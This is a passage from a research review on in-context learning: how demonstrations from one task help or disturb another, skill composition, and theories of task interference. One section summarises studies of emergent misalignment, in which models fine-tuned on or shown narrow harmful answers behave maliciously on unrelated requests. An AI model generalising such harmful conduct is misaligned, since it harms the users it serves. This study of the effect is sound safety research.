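Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure of disturbance that requires no correct answers. Let u be the new request, h the history, and r* the answer that the model would give with no history. The sensitivity to a switch is

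τ = E[log(P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h))],

averaged over requests and histories. A positive τ means that the history makes the model less likely to give its original answer. But a changed answer may be a better one. Llama's highest τ on algebra, 31.5, came from a history of other algebra questions, which lowered its accuracy by only 1.4%. The measure detects that a history matters without showing whether it does harm.

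To test whether the change of task caused the drops in accuracy, or whether any earlier text would have done the same, Gupta and colleagues generated random conversations and used them as the history for the two open models. Sentiment accuracy stayed the same, but algebra accuracy changed for both models, more for Llama. The researchers concluded that the task switch was the main cause of the drops, though Llama's result suggests that irrelevant text alone accounts for part of its loss.

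After a task switch, GPT-3.5 and Mistral also answered multiple-choice questions more often in a format that the scoring program could not read, and GPT-4 and Llama did the same on sentiment tasks.

### Larger models and harder reasoning

The most extensive recent evidence comes from *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, April 2026), which tested open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on six reasoning benchmarks. Four test logical deduction (ProntoQA, FOLIO, ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction), one has school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and one has law-school reasoning questions (AR-LSAT). All but AR-LSAT also served as sources of demonstrations, giving 25 source-target pairs. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, told the model to reason briefly in steps and end with a final answer in a fixed form, so format should explain less of any gain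 than it did for LLaMA-2 7B.

Demonstrations from a different task often hurt small models but rarely hurt the largest Gemma. With source examples chosen by similarity of meaning, Gemma3-4B did worse than zero-shot in 13 of the 25 directions, Gemma3-12B in about ten, and Gemma3-27B in five, each time by less than one percentage point. The 27B model gained the most on LogicalDeduction, where examples from ProofWriter raised its score by 12.3 points to 90.0%.

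The count of five is less reliable than the large gains. A zero-shot prompt contains no source material, so its score should not depend on the source. Yet Gemma3-27B's zero-shot score on the law-school questions is 34.8% in the comparison with FOLIO and 40.0% in the comparison with ProntoQA. The 2.2-point gain from FOLIO would be a 3-point loss if measured against the higher score. The zero-shot score on LogicalDeduction varied by only about one point, far less than the gains there.

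In models with 3 to 7 billion weights, accuracy had little relation to the number of source examples or fell as more were added, while in models with 12 to 32 billion it tended to rise. Liu and colleagues explain this pattern by an "example absorption threshold". They argue that below a certain capacity, surface differences between the source and target tasks interfere with a model's performance, while a model above it can use the reasoning the tasks share and so benefits from more examples.

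That is evidence of a weak trend. Across all their results, the correlation between a model's size and how steadily it improved with more examples was only 0.21. They did not test whether behaviour changes at a particular size, and they ran no model with more than 32 billion weights. Large models also failed in some cases. For example, four mathematics examples lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on ProofWriter from 70.7% to 59.3%.

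The method for choosing examples mattered a great deal in some task pairs. With ProntoQA as the source and LogicalDeduction as the target, Gemma3-4B gained 2.0 points from examples chosen by meaning and lost 19.7 from examples chosen by shared words. Across all models and transfer directions, neither method did better overall, so neither is a safe default.

#### Shared reasoning or a worked example of any kind

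Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to repaired reasoning. In one case, Gemma3-27B skipped a necessary step in a deduction when it had no examples, but included it after seeing a source problem with a similar chain of reasoning. They also took the LogicalDeduction questions that the model got right only with source examples, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, sort the queries and examples by the shape of their reasoning, such as a single chain or two branches that meet. On one common shape, examples chosen by meaning repaired 53% to 66% of the failures, compared with 18% to 26% for examples chosen by shared words.

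This analysis covers only the successes. Almost any change to a prompt turns some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, so the case for shared structure would need a comparison with the questions that the model newly or still got wrong when given source examples. The results for LogicalDeduction also suggest that a good part of the benefit comes from seeing any problem worked through in careful steps. Gemma3-27B gained 8.3 points there from school mathematics, the same as from FOLIO, though it gained more from ProntoQA (10.3) and ProofWriter (12.3).

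### Why the findings seem to disagree

Source examples helped the smallest model, LLaMA-2 7B, most in Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, and the largest Gemma model, Gemma3-27B, most in Liu and colleagues' tests. The examples helped these two models in different ways. They showed LLaMA-2 7B what an answer looks like, which stronger models and instruction-tuned ones mostly don't need. Gemma3-27B already had instructions for the form of its answer, and the examples helped it with reasoning. Smaller models used that help less reliably.

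Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gupta and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 7B on news summaries are an example. A history of questions about tweets raised its score by 11.7% over zero-shot, and a history of other summaries raised it by 158.8%. Measured against the second history, the first produces a loss:

100 × (1.117 − 2.588) / 2.588 ≈ −57%.

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, use this same-task baseline throughout. They argue that it isolates the effect of switching tasks, because both prompts contain the same number of preceding examples. With this baseline, however, a drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean that the examples from the other task did harm, since they may just have been less helpful than examples from the target task.

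The tests covered six datasets, three of text and three that pair images with text, and four models that accept both. Moving from text examples to an image task hurt performance much more than the reverse. With five examples in the history, GPT-4.1-mini's performance fell 35.5% when moving from text to images and 4.5% when moving from images to text, and the other three models showed the same imbalance. The largest single drop, 62.6%, came when GPT-4.1-mini moved from multiple-choice mathematics to short questions about pictures, with three examples in the history.

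Kawarada and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that share an answer format with pairs that don't. With five examples, a change of format lowered GPT-4.1-mini's performance by a further 6.6 percentage points, but it had no reliable effect on two of the other models, Gemma-3n and Pixtral. Few of their pairs share a format, so this estimate is rough. Performance did not reliably drop in any model when one task required reasoning and the other didn't. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' claim about the structure of the argument, because two tasks can both require reasoning without sharing any steps.

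When no examples of the target task are available, the safest demonstrations come from tasks with the same format. Similarity of subject is a less reliable guide. Gupta and colleagues asked four chatbots to rank how similar the study's tasks were, and the rankings only weakly predicted which task switches hurt performance.

### Conduct may spread further than skill

A manner of answering, such as curtness or malice, can apply to any question, whereas a rule for sorting film reviews doesn't help with a chemistry question. Most research on how harmful behavior spreads across tasks has used fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated requests, which is known as emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues reported in October 2025 that narrow examples in a prompt can have a similar effect.

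In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) regard emergent misalignment, at least in fine-tuned models, as ordinary generalisation that weakens with distance from the training data. They fine-tuned six models on harmful data, in 12 combinations of model and data, and had another model score the answers to new prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They also measured how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Answers to nearer prompts tended to be more harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Recasting the same content from advice into code, or from code into advice, also cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

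In the paper's one test of in-context learning, four models saw eight demonstrations of harmful answers and then received ordinary requests from chatbot users. Their answers averaged 17.5 on the harmfulness scale, compared with 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 49.9 under an instruction to behave maliciously. After the demonstrations, harmfulness did not decline with distance. The average correlation between the two was +0.43, although it was near zero for one model.

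The 17.5 figure does not show that a narrow set of examples affects responses on other tasks, because the eight demonstrations answered broad, general questions. Li and colleagues also appear to have measured distance from the insecure code used in fine-tuning, so a request they count as distant may be close to the demonstrations. They give no average for the same models without demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the 17.5 the demonstrations caused. A direct test would use harmful examples from a single narrow task and measure how the effect changes with distance from those examples.

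## Can a model combine or reuse what separate demonstrations taught it?

A query can need two skills at once that the prompt mostly shows separately, unlike the queries in Chatterjee and colleagues' mixed prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* with an invented notation. A star before two words means "give the opposite of each", and a hash sign after them means "swap them".

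| Part of the prompt | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple demonstration | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Simple demonstration | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Composite demonstration | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |
| Query | * Rich Humble # | (left for the model) |

The simple demonstrations use one operation each, and the composite one uses both. To answer the query, the model has to turn "Rich Humble" into "Poor Proud" and then swap the words, giving "Proud Poor". A common error was to apply only one operation, which gives "Poor Proud" or "Humble Rich". The models had already learned what opposites are, so the prompt only had to show what the symbols meant and how to combine them.

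### More practice on the parts, worse results on the whole

The researchers tested 12 open models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with up to 70 billion weights, on nine composite tasks. Each task combined two simple skills, such as capitalising a word and putting it in the past tense. The prompts contained 2 to 30 demonstrations of each simple skill and up to ten of the composite task, in random order.

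Composite demonstrations raised accuracy, but adding more demonstrations of the simple skills usually lowered it. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points as the number of demonstrations per simple skill rose from 2 to 30. For large models, accuracy fell little on the easier tasks, where it was already high, but fell a lot on opposites-and-swap. These drops are measured from a prompt with two demonstrations of each skill, so they don't show that a prompt with none would do better.

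The wrong answers suggest that the models matched the query to one kind of demonstration or another, and were more likely to match it to the more numerous kind. As the researchers added demonstrations of opposites alone, the models more often gave only the opposites. Conversely, composite demonstrations lowered accuracy on queries that needed only one skill.

The models matched the query to demonstrations largely by symbol. When Liu, Xu and colleagues replaced the star and hash in the composite demonstrations and the query with brackets from an unrelated task, the number of simple demonstrations made little difference. The number still mattered when they replaced the words and kept the symbols. They also compared Mistral-7B's attention outputs on 100 simple and 100 composite queries. Outputs for a simple and a composite query were about as similar as outputs for two queries of the same kind.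 The two kinds were easier to tell apart on a composite task that the model did well. This is a correlation in one model, but it fits the idea that the model had not processed the composite query as a combination.

### Marking the missing steps

Labeling demonstrations as simple or composite helps only partly. Tags such as "simple1" and "composite" raised average accuracy for each of the nine models tested, by 0.1 to 11.4 points, but extra simple demonstrations still hurt performance.

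Adding a chain of thought to the composite demonstrations did not remove the harm either. For the query "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as its intermediate step. It should then have only swapped the two words, but it also replaced each with its opposite again and answered "Respect Grow".

The remedy that worked best treats each simple demonstration as a composite one with steps missing:

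| Demonstration | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap only | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Listless Humble # | Humble Listless |

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the nine tasks, with 30 demonstrations of each simple skill and two composite ones.

| Model | No steps shown | Ordinary chain of thought | Missing steps marked |
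|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| Average of all 12 models | 63.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 |

Marking the steps worked better than showing no steps in 11 of the 12 models. It also gives the model part of the solution, because whoever writes the prompt must know how many steps the task has and where each skill belongs.

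Liu, Xu and colleagues also show mathematically why this information is valuable. Suppose a task has T steps, each using one rule from a finite set H. A learner that sees k composite demonstrations and ignores the steps can, with probability at least 1 − δ, keep its error rate below

(T ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k.

The number of demonstrations needed for a given error therefore grows in proportion to T. If the learner knows which step each simple demonstration illustrates, and the composite demonstrations show their intermediate results, the number of demonstrations it needs for each step grows only with the logarithm of T. A learner that can't tell the kinds of demonstration apart is bound to fail on some tasks. The positive results show that a suitable learning method exists, but not that language models use it.

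### From D tasks to D^T

Writing out the steps also matters when a model learns to compose during training. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied families of tasks with T steps and D options per step, giving D^T tasks in all. They asked how many of these a model must train on before it can do the others from demonstrations. The demonstrations come from the new task itself, so the experiment tests generalisation to a new task, and the prompt does not have to supply the parts separately.

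The theorem covers tasks with T steps and D options at each step. If a suitable learner trains on about D ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks, with unlimited data on each, it needs only a modest number of demonstrations of a new task to identify it, with a failure rate of at most 2%. With ten options and three steps, that means training on about 80 of the 1,000 possible tasks.

The probability that a particular option at a particular step appears in none of n random tasks is (1 − 1/D)^n, which is at most e^(−n/D). For n = D ln(100DT), that is at most 1/(100DT). There are DT such options, so the probability that training misses any of them is at most 1%. If it misses none, every new task is a new arrangement of parts seen in training, and the demonstrations only have to show which parts it uses.

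The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on parity puzzles to see whether they could do this in practice. Each puzzle has a hidden set of positions in a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. If the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 gives 1. A chain of thought records the running result after each hidden position, which here is 1, then 0, then 1.

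Without these steps, the models did only slightly better than chance on unseen puzzles, however many puzzles they had trained on, but with them they generalised almost perfectly. For strings of 15 digits with seven hidden positions, training on about 122 of the 6,435 possible puzzles gave over 95% accuracy on unseen ones. According to the theory, a model that must answer in one step has no smaller parts to reuse, because each set of positions is a separate option.

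Whether a model can combine what it learned also depends on the choice of training tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed from training every puzzle whose second hidden position was the fifth digit, and accuracy on those puzzles was 45.6%, about chance. When they instead removed every puzzle that used both the fourth and sixth digits, accuracy on the missing combination was 96.2%. The model could combine digits from separate training puzzles, but it could not use a familiar digit at a step where that digit had never been used in training.

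The same pattern held for arithmetic, where training on a few hundred sequences of additions and multiplications was enough for the model to handle a family of over 33 million. It also held for translating a word through a chain of languages, but the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, which is faster than the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that this happens because errors build up along the chain.

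Training can also teach a model to combine parts that it sees only in the prompt. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which an object's shape, its colour and a neighbouring object each signal a change, such as a rotation or a move. The prompt shows the changes singly and in pairs, and the query requires all three. A model with only 5.7 million weights, trained on many such puzzles with constantly changing rules, did far better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, a reasoning model run at its low effort setting. This shows that a model can learn to combine changes shown in a prompt, but not that the small model is a better general reasoner, because it had been trained on this kind of puzzle and the others had not.

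A model can also fail to combine two skills because it hasn't reliably learned one of them. In *BDH-CQ* (2026), a model that reasons in its internal representations could reflect and move a pattern in the same task on most colour layouts. It failed all 72 attempts to combine a colour swap with a move, but it had managed the colour swap alone in only 26 of 72 attempts.

### Building a map without using it

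Reusing something learned earlier in a prompt can be difficult even when there is only one thing to reuse. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long walk across it, listing each word as the walk reached it. Earlier work had found that a model's representations of the words gradually come to mirror the grid. One measure of this is

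E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the representation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. A low E means that neighbouring words have similar representations.

The researchers then tested whether models could use this map in a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and then a new word to which the model had to apply the rule. If a column reads apple, chair, river, cloud, then "apple" should give "river". Four open models, three from the Gemma-3 family and OLMo-2 13B, did badly on most versions and scored only about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert", meaning it is present but has no effect on the answer.

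The model struggled even to continue the walk when a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the map was just as good. Reasoning models did better in some cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid also helped, but did not bring them to full accuracy.

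### Demonstrations of how to use a map

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues replied in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that models can learn to use the map if the prompt shows them how. Each of their demonstrations was a solved problem with its own walk, word pairs and answer. The words changed places from one demonstration to the next, so the model could not copy an answer. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three solved problems, with the words arranged the same way in all three.

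In three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 32, even when the demonstrations used grids of a different shape from the query's. A simple classifier could recover the map from the model's representations equally well with or without demonstrations, which suggests that they didn't improve the map itself. But demonstrations did increase the map's effect on the answer. Erasing the part of the representation that encoded the map reduced the probability of the correct word more than erasing an unrelated part of the same size, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations.

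Much of the gain in accuracy came from ruling out words that had already appeared. On the 4-by-4 grid, no word appears in two pairs, so the six pairs and the query use up 13 of the 16 words. A model that notices this can guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time. Lepori and colleagues measured 40% accuracy on the same grid, also with six pairs for the two-step rule, which is not far above the accuracy from guessing.

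Matsutani and colleagues tested for this shortcut by shuffling the query's walk, which destroys the information about the grid. The Qwen3 models did almost as well on the shuffled walks, so they must have relied heavily on elimination. Shuffling clearly lowered the accuracy of the closed models Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini-3.8-Flash, so they were using the map. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, even with its reasoning turned off and its answer limited to one word.

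Demonstrations also helped open models make legal moves in the board game Othello, choose actions on unfamiliar websites and score higher on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The ARC-AGI result is weak evidence that the models can solve the puzzles, because they rarely got a whole grid right and the researchers counted correct cells instead. Copying the input grid scores over 50% on that measure.

### How far the older results apply

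Failure rates from older models are not a safe guide to how current ones perform. GPT-5 failed on grids in one study and GPT-6.1-Terra succeeded in the next, but the prompts also differed, so the improvement is not all due to the newer model. In the star-and-hash test, an ordinary chain of thought lowered Llama-13B's accuracy by 5 points but raised the much newer Llama-3.3 70B's by 15. The steps that reasoning models write unprompted should help them in the same way.

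Training may also help models combine what they learn. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on problems that chained three functions. Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning raised accuracy by 43.7 points on single functions and by an average of 40.3 points on unseen combinations. However, those models learned the functions in training, whereas a model given new symbols in a prompt must learn them from the prompt. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that most earlier analyses of composition used supervised or tightly controlled settings, so they do not directly show how post-training changes composition in modern models.

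The advice to mark which step an example illustrates is more likely to apply to other models than the size of any performance loss, because it removes an ambiguity that is in the prompt whichever model is used. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or anything stronger, so it is not known whether extra simple demonstrations still hurt the best current models.

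## Why do examples of one task disturb the answer to another?

Correct examples can lower accuracy because they belong to a different task. Researchers offer two main explanations. The model may infer from the prompt which task it faces, and source-task examples point to the wrong one. Or attention may add up information from all the examples, so the rules of different tasks blend. A clear label or a few target-task examples should settle which task the user means, but they may not undo blending.

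### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set out the first explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that all the sentences in a pretraining document share a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. To predict text well, a model must infer this concept from the preceding text, and it does the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most probable concept links names to nationalities, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

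In symbols, the probability of an answer y is

p(y | prompt) = ∫ p(y | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ.

Here θ is a possible task, p(θ | prompt) is the probability of that task given the prompt, and p(y | θ, prompt) is the probability of the answer y if θ is the task. The integral averages the answer's probability over all possible tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, p(θ | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | θ) p(θ), the probability of the prompt under that task multiplied by how common the task was in pretraining.

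After n demonstrations of a true task θ*, the weight of any other task θ is multiplied by exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the log of the ratio of the prompt's probability under θ to its probability under θ*, divided by n. If rₙ(θ) stays below zero, the weight of the wrong task shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's answers then approach the best possible ones, provided each example gives more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure.

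Their proof assumes that all the demonstrations and the query share one task. By the same arithmetic, demonstrations from a different source task make the target task less probable. Suppose an instruction makes the target task 100 times as probable as the source, and each source demonstration fits the source task five times better than it fits the target. After two demonstrations the target is still four times as probable as the source, but after three the source is 1.25 times as probable as the target. The query is also evidence of which task is intended. A chemistry question fits a review-sorting task so badly that it may outweigh many reviews, so demonstrations should be most likely to disturb the answer when the query could belong to either task.

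Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. Small transformers trained on this text were more accurate when prompts had more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed in models trained on a single concept or on text with random transitions between tokens. In one variant with more predictable text, a few examples of the correct task lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level, and further examples restored it. Xie and colleagues suggested that the unfamiliar structure of a prompt is itself distracting at first.

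Real models are not strict Bayesian reasoners. A Bayesian predictor should ignore the order of the examples when it carries no information, yet reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points even in these small transformers. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistical models, cites further evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a predictor's forecasts do not drift on average as it adds its own simulated data to the evidence. The Bayesian account is therefore better for predicting which way examples push an answer than for calculating exact probabilities.

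### What a description of the task is worth

A cross-task prompt usually describes the target task, and this description is evidence against the source task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, November 2026) measures how much such descriptions are worth. In its mathematical model, a task consists of d unknown numbers, and a description gives a guess at each. The description's specificity c is 1/τ², where τ is the typical size of the error in each guess, so a description whose guesses are off by about 0.1 has a specificity of 100.

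If nothing else is known about the task, a description that is certain to concern the right task replaces about c + d + 1 demonstrations. The expected error is d/c with the description alone and d/(t − d − 1) after t demonstrations. These are equal when t = c + d + 1. With five unknown numbers (d = 5) and a specificity of 100 (c = 100), the description replaces about 106 demonstrations.

Even a small chance that the description concerns another task removes most of this value. If the description is right 90% of the time, it is worth only 4.7 demonstrations in a prompt that has none, and making it more specific barely helps. After 100 demonstrations, it is worth another 83.5 demonstrations, because the first 100 show whether it is right.

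Relying too heavily on a doubtful description can be worse than having none. Let p be the probability that the description concerns the right task, and let a be the weight a predictor gives it, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it completely). Before any demonstrations, the expected error in Nguyen and colleagues' model works out as

d[τ₀² − (2ap − a²)(τ₀² − τ²)],

where τ₀² is the variance of each unknown number when there is no description. Without a description the error is dτ₀², so the description raises the error whenever a is more than 2p. A predictor that follows it completely is therefore worse off if the description is wrong more than half the time. The best weight is p itself.

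Language models came close to this ideal mainly when they reasoned first. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models a few random numbers and asked for the next one, sometimes adding a sentence about the average. The most specific sentence helped a Bayesian predictor as much as 34.6 more numbers would have. No model got even a third of that benefit without reasoning, but GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian predictor when they reasoned. When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the sentence was wrong, the benefit to the Bayesian predictor fell to 5.0 numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 again matched this with reasoning, but got a benefit of only about one number without it.

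These models could evidently discount a misleading description when the numbers contradicted it. But the numbers always came from the target task, so the experiment does not show whether a good description can protect a model from misleading demonstrations.

### How attention blends tasks

The second explanation is based on how transformers combine information. To process a token, an attention head (one of many small units in each layer) scores the earlier tokens for relevance and combines their information, weighted by those scores. Standard models use softmax attention, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and can put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. Linear attention omits softmax, which makes it easier to analyse but less able to single out the relevant examples.

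Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, worked out what a single layer of linear attention does when several tasks follow one another in a prompt. Each task s has its own rule, y = w_s·x, and M demonstrations. The attention is masked, meaning that each token can draw only on what came before it. For a query x_q that belongs to task t, the trained layer predicts

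ŷ_t = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ · [1 / (t(M + 1))] · Σ_{s≤t} Σᵢ x_{s,i} y_{s,i}.

The double sum adds up the product of input and output for every demonstration of every task so far. The matrix Γ corrects for the spread of the inputs, and is close to the identity matrix when the inputs have unit variance and the training prompts were long. With one-dimensional inputs, each product xy equals w_s x², which averages to w_s. The layer therefore estimates the average slope of all the tasks so far and applies it to the query.

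Under the same conditions, the expected squared error has three parts:

E[(ŷ_t − y_t)²] = ε² + [(d + 1)M / (t²(M + 1)²)] Σ_{s≤t} ‖w_s‖² + ‖[M / (t(M + 1))] Σ_{s≤t} w_s − w_t‖².

The first part, ε², is the irreducible error that even the best linear rule would make. It is zero here because the tasks are linear and have no noise. The second is variance, the error from having a limited sample of demonstrations, which shrinks as M grows. The third is bias, the gap between the average rule and the current one. With many demonstrations, the bias approaches ‖w̄ − w_t‖² rather than zero, where w̄ is the plain average of the rules so far.

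Suppose the earlier task is y = 2x and the current one is y = −x. The average slope is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so with many demonstrations the prediction approaches 0.5x. It misses the correct answer by 1.5x, and the mean squared error is 1.5² = 2.25. If the earlier task is y = 1.2x and the current one is y = x, the prediction approaches 1.1x and the error is 0.1² = 0.01. The table shows the error that the formula gives for different numbers of demonstrations.

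| Demonstrations per task | Current task alone | y = 1.2x, then y = x | y = 2x, then y = −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 2.25 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.01 | 2.25 |

The similar task helps when there are few demonstrations, because it adds data about nearly the same slope. It starts to hurt at around 100 demonstrations per task, by which point the layer could have learned the current slope accurately without it. The opposing task always hurts. For comparison, a predictor that always answered zero would have an error of only 1.

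The same averaging produces a kind of forgetting. If a user returns to the first task after the second, the prediction is 0.5x instead of 2x, even though all the examples of y = 2x are still in the prompt. Li, Ding and Hu state that a later task causes more forgetting the more it resembles the earlier one, but their formula implies the opposite. With two tasks and many demonstrations, the prediction for the first task changes by half the difference between the two rules, so a second task identical to the first causes no forgetting.

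### Does the theory describe real transformers?

Real transformers have many layers and softmax attention, and their prompts often label the tasks, so they need not average over the whole prompt. *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025) showed that even linear attention can separate tasks if it has a suitable gate. A gate multiplies the information stored so far by a number that depends on the current token. If that number is close to zero at the boundary between tasks, the model discards the information from the earlier task, and in the example above it would correctly predict −x.

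The gate needs a signal to act on. In *Gating is Weighting*, models trained on prompts with markers between tasks could, under some conditions, reach the lowest error possible for this kind of model, and models trained without markers always did worse. The simplest gates can only reduce the weight of earlier examples, so an older example can never count for more than a newer one, even if the older one is more relevant.

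Li, Ding and Hu tested their predictions on small GPT-2-style transformers they trained from scratch on linear rules. With five tasks in a row, error on the first task fell steadily with more demonstrations. On later tasks, it rose to a peak at about three demonstrations per task before falling, much as in the last column of the table. Error also grew with the angle between the tasks' rules. These models had up to 12 layers and softmax attention, so blending is not just a product of the simplified mathematics.

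Their results on more complex rules are harder to interpret. In one test, each rule depended on only a few of the inputs, and the researchers scaled errors from 0 to 1. The error on the fifth task rose from 0.33 with seven demonstrations per task to 0.85 with nine, which they attribute to interference from earlier tasks. But every error above 0.7 came from a prompt with more than 40 items (demonstrations plus queries), and no shorter prompt had an error above 0.42. This sharp break suggests that the model could not handle prompts beyond a certain length, whereas the theory predicts that interference levels off gradually.

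They also tested a ready-made language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with film-review sentiment as the first task and news topics as the second. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Demonstrations per task | Topics alone | Topics after sentiment | Sentiment alone | Sentiment, after both sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
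| 5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| 19 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 92.2 | 53.6 |

The two halves of the table support different explanations. On news topics, the loss disappeared as the model saw more examples of the right task. The Bayesian account predicts this, but the linear model, which has a permanent bias, does not. On sentiment, most of the loss remained even when the prompt contained up to 19 sentiment examples and a heading that named the final task, which fits the linear model better.

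However, the sentiment scores do not show that the model blended two rules. The model could write any answer, so it may often have answered with a news topic, much as LLaMA-2 answered sentiment questions with part-of-speech tags.

Li, Ding and Hu argue that interference should dominate in practice because a large language model represents different language tasks in nearly unrelated directions. They did not measure this, and source examples helped in many cases, which is evidence against their claim as a general rule.

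### Evidence that models can keep tasks apart

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*. Their tasks were random Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Because the chains were random, the model could not use facts learned in pretraining. The researchers showed a model 500 steps of a target chain, then steps from another chain, and tested how well it could still predict the target. A score of 1 means the predicted probabilities are exactly right, and 0 means they are no better than treating all states as equally likely.

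LLaMA3-8B retained the target chain well when its 500 steps were split into five blocks with other chains in between. On chains with eight states, it scored 0.78 at first and 0.79 after 600 further steps of another chain. Small networks that learned the same sequences by updating their weights scored between 0.45 and 0.54 after those 600 steps. Retention was best when the gaps between target blocks were 100 to 400 steps long.

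When the target steps came in one continuous block, though, performance dropped sharply as soon as the block ended. The number of target steps was the same, so the difference must come from the arrangement. Alternating blocks may teach the model that the prompt switches between tasks and that a label marks each switch. Labels improved retention in every arrangement, most of all in the alternating one. The labels, such as "target task" and "interference task", also gave the model a strong hint.

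The two papers are compatible because they tested different conditions. Kang and colleagues found good retention when the task kept returning under a clear label, while Li, Ding and Hu found large losses when each task appeared once. A conversation that changes subject without warning is closer to the second case. The Markov-chain experiment also did not measure whether a model can start a new task undisturbed by earlier ones, which is different from retaining an old task.

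### Copying patterns and summarising tasks

One possible cause of such disturbances is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more probable when A appears again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head attends to B because B's record matches the current token, A.

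This rule works for any A and B, including random tokens. Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser version, which also matches similar tokens, accounts for most in-context learning. The rule could cause errors in a cross-task prompt. If "D" followed "Answer:" in the source example, an induction head would make "D" more likely after the next "Answer:", whatever the question. This may be why LLaMA-2 13B sometimes copied the source answer.

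The evidence that induction heads matter is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves. Switching these heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

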